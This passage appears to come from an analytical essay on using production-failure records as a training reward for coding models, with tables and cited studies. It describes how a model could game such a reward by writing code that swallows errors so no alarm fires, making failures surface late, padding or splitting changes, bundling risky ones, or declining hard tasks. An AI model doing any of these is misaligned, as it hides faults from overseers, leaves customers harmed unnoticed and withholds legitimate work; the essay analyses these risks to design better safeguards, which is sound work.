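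A model also writes some of the code that detects failures. In the shop's split-payment code, a failed bank payment could raise an error that shows up on a graph. The model could instead write code that catches the error, marks the order "pending" and carries on. The customer loses the gift-card money either way, but in the second version no alarm goes off. Lalkaka says bad changes most often go unnoticed because the software lacks instrumentation, the code that reports how it is behaving. So even a model that can't relabel an incident could learn to write changes that rarely lead anyone to declare one.

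So the fourth premise doesn't hold by default. A company would have to keep looking for exploits and repairing the reward, as Cursor does, but with weeks between a behavior and its consequences.

### Choosing what to penalize

The design of the penalty determines which shortcuts increase a model's reward. Suppose a model receives 100 tasks. Eighty are easy, worth 1 point each to the company, and fail 0.5% of the time. Twenty are hard, worth 5 points each, and fail 8% of the time. If the model completes each task in one change, it does 180 points of work and causes two failures on average. The company ships five changes per deployment and loses 20 points for each failure.

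| What the model does | Failures per change | Failures per deployment | Work minus cost of recorded failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completes every task in one change | 2.0% | 10% | 140 |
| Splits each hard task into five changes | 1.1% | 5.6% | 140 |
| Adds 100 trivial changes | 1.0% | 5% | 140 |
| Declines the hard tasks | 0.5% | 2.5% | 72 |
| Writes code so that half the failures surface too late to count | 1.0% | 5% | 160 |

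(The table assumes that splitting a task doesn't make it safer, that trivial changes are worth nothing and never fail, and that each failure occurs in a different deployment.)

Both rates improve under every shortcut, and they improve most when the model declines the hard tasks, which make up more than half of the useful work. A penalty per deployment also falls on the four other changes shipped with the faulty one. If the model could choose which changes ship together, it could put two risky ones in the same deployment so that two failures counted as one.

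Counting useful work helps, but only if the company subtracts a penalty for failures from the work instead of dividing failures by it. When the model declines the hard tasks, failures per 100 points of work fall from 1.1 to 0.5, so the ratio also rewards avoidance. With subtraction, declining those tasks cuts the score from 140 to 72, and splitting or padding doesn't raise it. The score still doesn't penalize late failures.

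The size of the penalty also matters. A model that maximizes this score will attempt a task only if the chance of failure is below the task's value divided by the penalty for a failure. For a hard task worth 5 points, with a penalty of 20, that limit is 25%. The actual chance of failure is 8%, so the model will attempt the task. If the company raises the penalty to 100 points, the limit drops to 5% and the model will decline every hard task.

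Cursor Tab works the same way, but a missing suggestion does little harm because the programmer keeps typing. If a model declines to replace the shop's outdated payments library, either the library stays or a person replaces it. Suppose the person would have a 10% chance of causing a failure, compared with the model's 8%. At 100 points per failure, the company would expect to lose 5 points on the person's work (5 − 10) and only 3 on the model's (5 − 8), so it should prefer that the model do the work. A refusal should therefore get the score expected without the model, which is rarely zero.

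The company would still have to measure useful work, and the obvious measures can also be gamed. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that maintainers merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. Rewarding each merge would therefore favor documentation, while rewarding each line would bring back GitHub's surplus comments. People could assign each task a value before the model receives it, which would be harder to exploit but would take some of the time the model was meant to save.

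### What would failures add to tests and review?

The fifth premise is true in one sense. A change that fails in production has usually passed its tests and review, so the failure provides information that they did not.

A company can often make better use of a production failure by turning it into a test. After the gift-card fault, an engineer can write a test that makes the bank payment fail and checks that the money returns to the card. A model can then attempt the task a thousand times, getting each result in seconds and without harming anyone. The test also shows which version of the code is at fault, so the company no longer has to infer this from a revert.

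Some failures are hard to reproduce in tests, particularly those that depend on heavy traffic, unusual timing or other companies' services. Zhu and colleagues mention a Google agent that wrote plausible tests to reproduce 28% of about 80 bugs that people had reported. Models have improved a great deal since, so the share is probably higher now. A reward based directly on production failures would also cover the failures that tests miss, but people find those the hardest to trace to a change.

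Another alternative is to learn the reward from ordinary code repairs. The largest model that Paul and colleagues trained picked the more secure of two versions of a piece of code 94.6% of the time, compared with 78.3% for Athene-RM-70B, one of the stronger existing models. Much of its training data consisted of code before and after people improved it. These edits cover security and efficiency, which unit tests rarely do, and there are far more of them than there are incidents.

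Production failures are therefore somewhat useful as a direct reward, but less than they first seem. They may be most useful for helping the company decide which tests to write.

### Four ways to use the record

Training a model directly on failures is one of at least four uses for the same record:

| Use | What a failure does | Effect of a month's delay | Main weakness | Closest published example |
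| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training reward | Makes the model less likely to write similar code | Severe, because the model has changed | The model learns to avoid recorded failures by any cheap route | None |
| Label for a risk model that supplies the reward | Corrects the risk model | Mild, if the risk model is updated regularly | The coding model learns what the risk model overlooks | Wang and colleagues' critic, trained on surviving code |
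| Permission to merge | Restricts the source of the change | A bad source can keep merging for a month | A clean record may be luck | Meta's RADAR |
| Evaluation only | Counts against the model in a comparison | Postpones the result | It takes many changes | Studies of revert rates |

A risk model can score every change immediately, including several attempts at the same task, and can learn from old changes regardless of who wrote them. If its scores match the true probabilities of failure, they give the same average reward as the failures themselves, with much less noise. Meta's Diff Risk Score is an obvious candidate, although its raw scores aren't true probabilities and Meta has only described using it to rank and gate changes.

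A coding model trained to lower its Diff Risk Score might learn to write longer test plans instead of safer code. The risk model may also stop working as the coding model changes. When Wang and colleagues used a critic trained only on outcomes to choose among four attempts, it beat random choice by 7.0 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did 8.1 points worse than random for Claude Opus 4.5. Training the critic to also recognize 24 kinds of behavior, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request, gave gains of 3.9 and 2.6 points. That is an improvement, but a coding model would change more during training than these two models from the same company differ.

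Using a runbook's record to decide whether its changes may merge creates much less pressure to game the record than using it as reward, because the model isn't trained to improve it. People can still rewrite a runbook until it qualifies. Adams and colleagues say that RADAR may block one runbook because of its reverts while allowing another that makes identical edits. A team could therefore try to escape a bad record by starting again under a new name, although the new runbook would first need a minimum number of merged changes.

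Evaluating coding models is the least demanding use of production failure data. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that developers reverted those from the coding agent Codex at about half the rate of those written by people. They reverted those from Devin, another agent, at about 1.3 times the human rate. The other three agents showed no clear difference from people. Maintainers chose which tasks each agent got, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning tasks to an old and a new model, then waiting a month or more before comparing them.

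Even evaluation creates some pressure if the company uses it to choose between many versions of a model, because the winner may have scored best partly by luck. The company should test the winner again on new changes before trusting the improvement.

A company that trains a model on its failure record also makes that record less reliable as a check on the training. Evaluating the model on services left out of training would show whether it had merely memorized the quirks of particular code. It wouldn't show whether the model had learned to hide errors or write faults that surface late, because neither set of records would include them. To find those, engineers would have to review a random sample of changes with no recorded failure.
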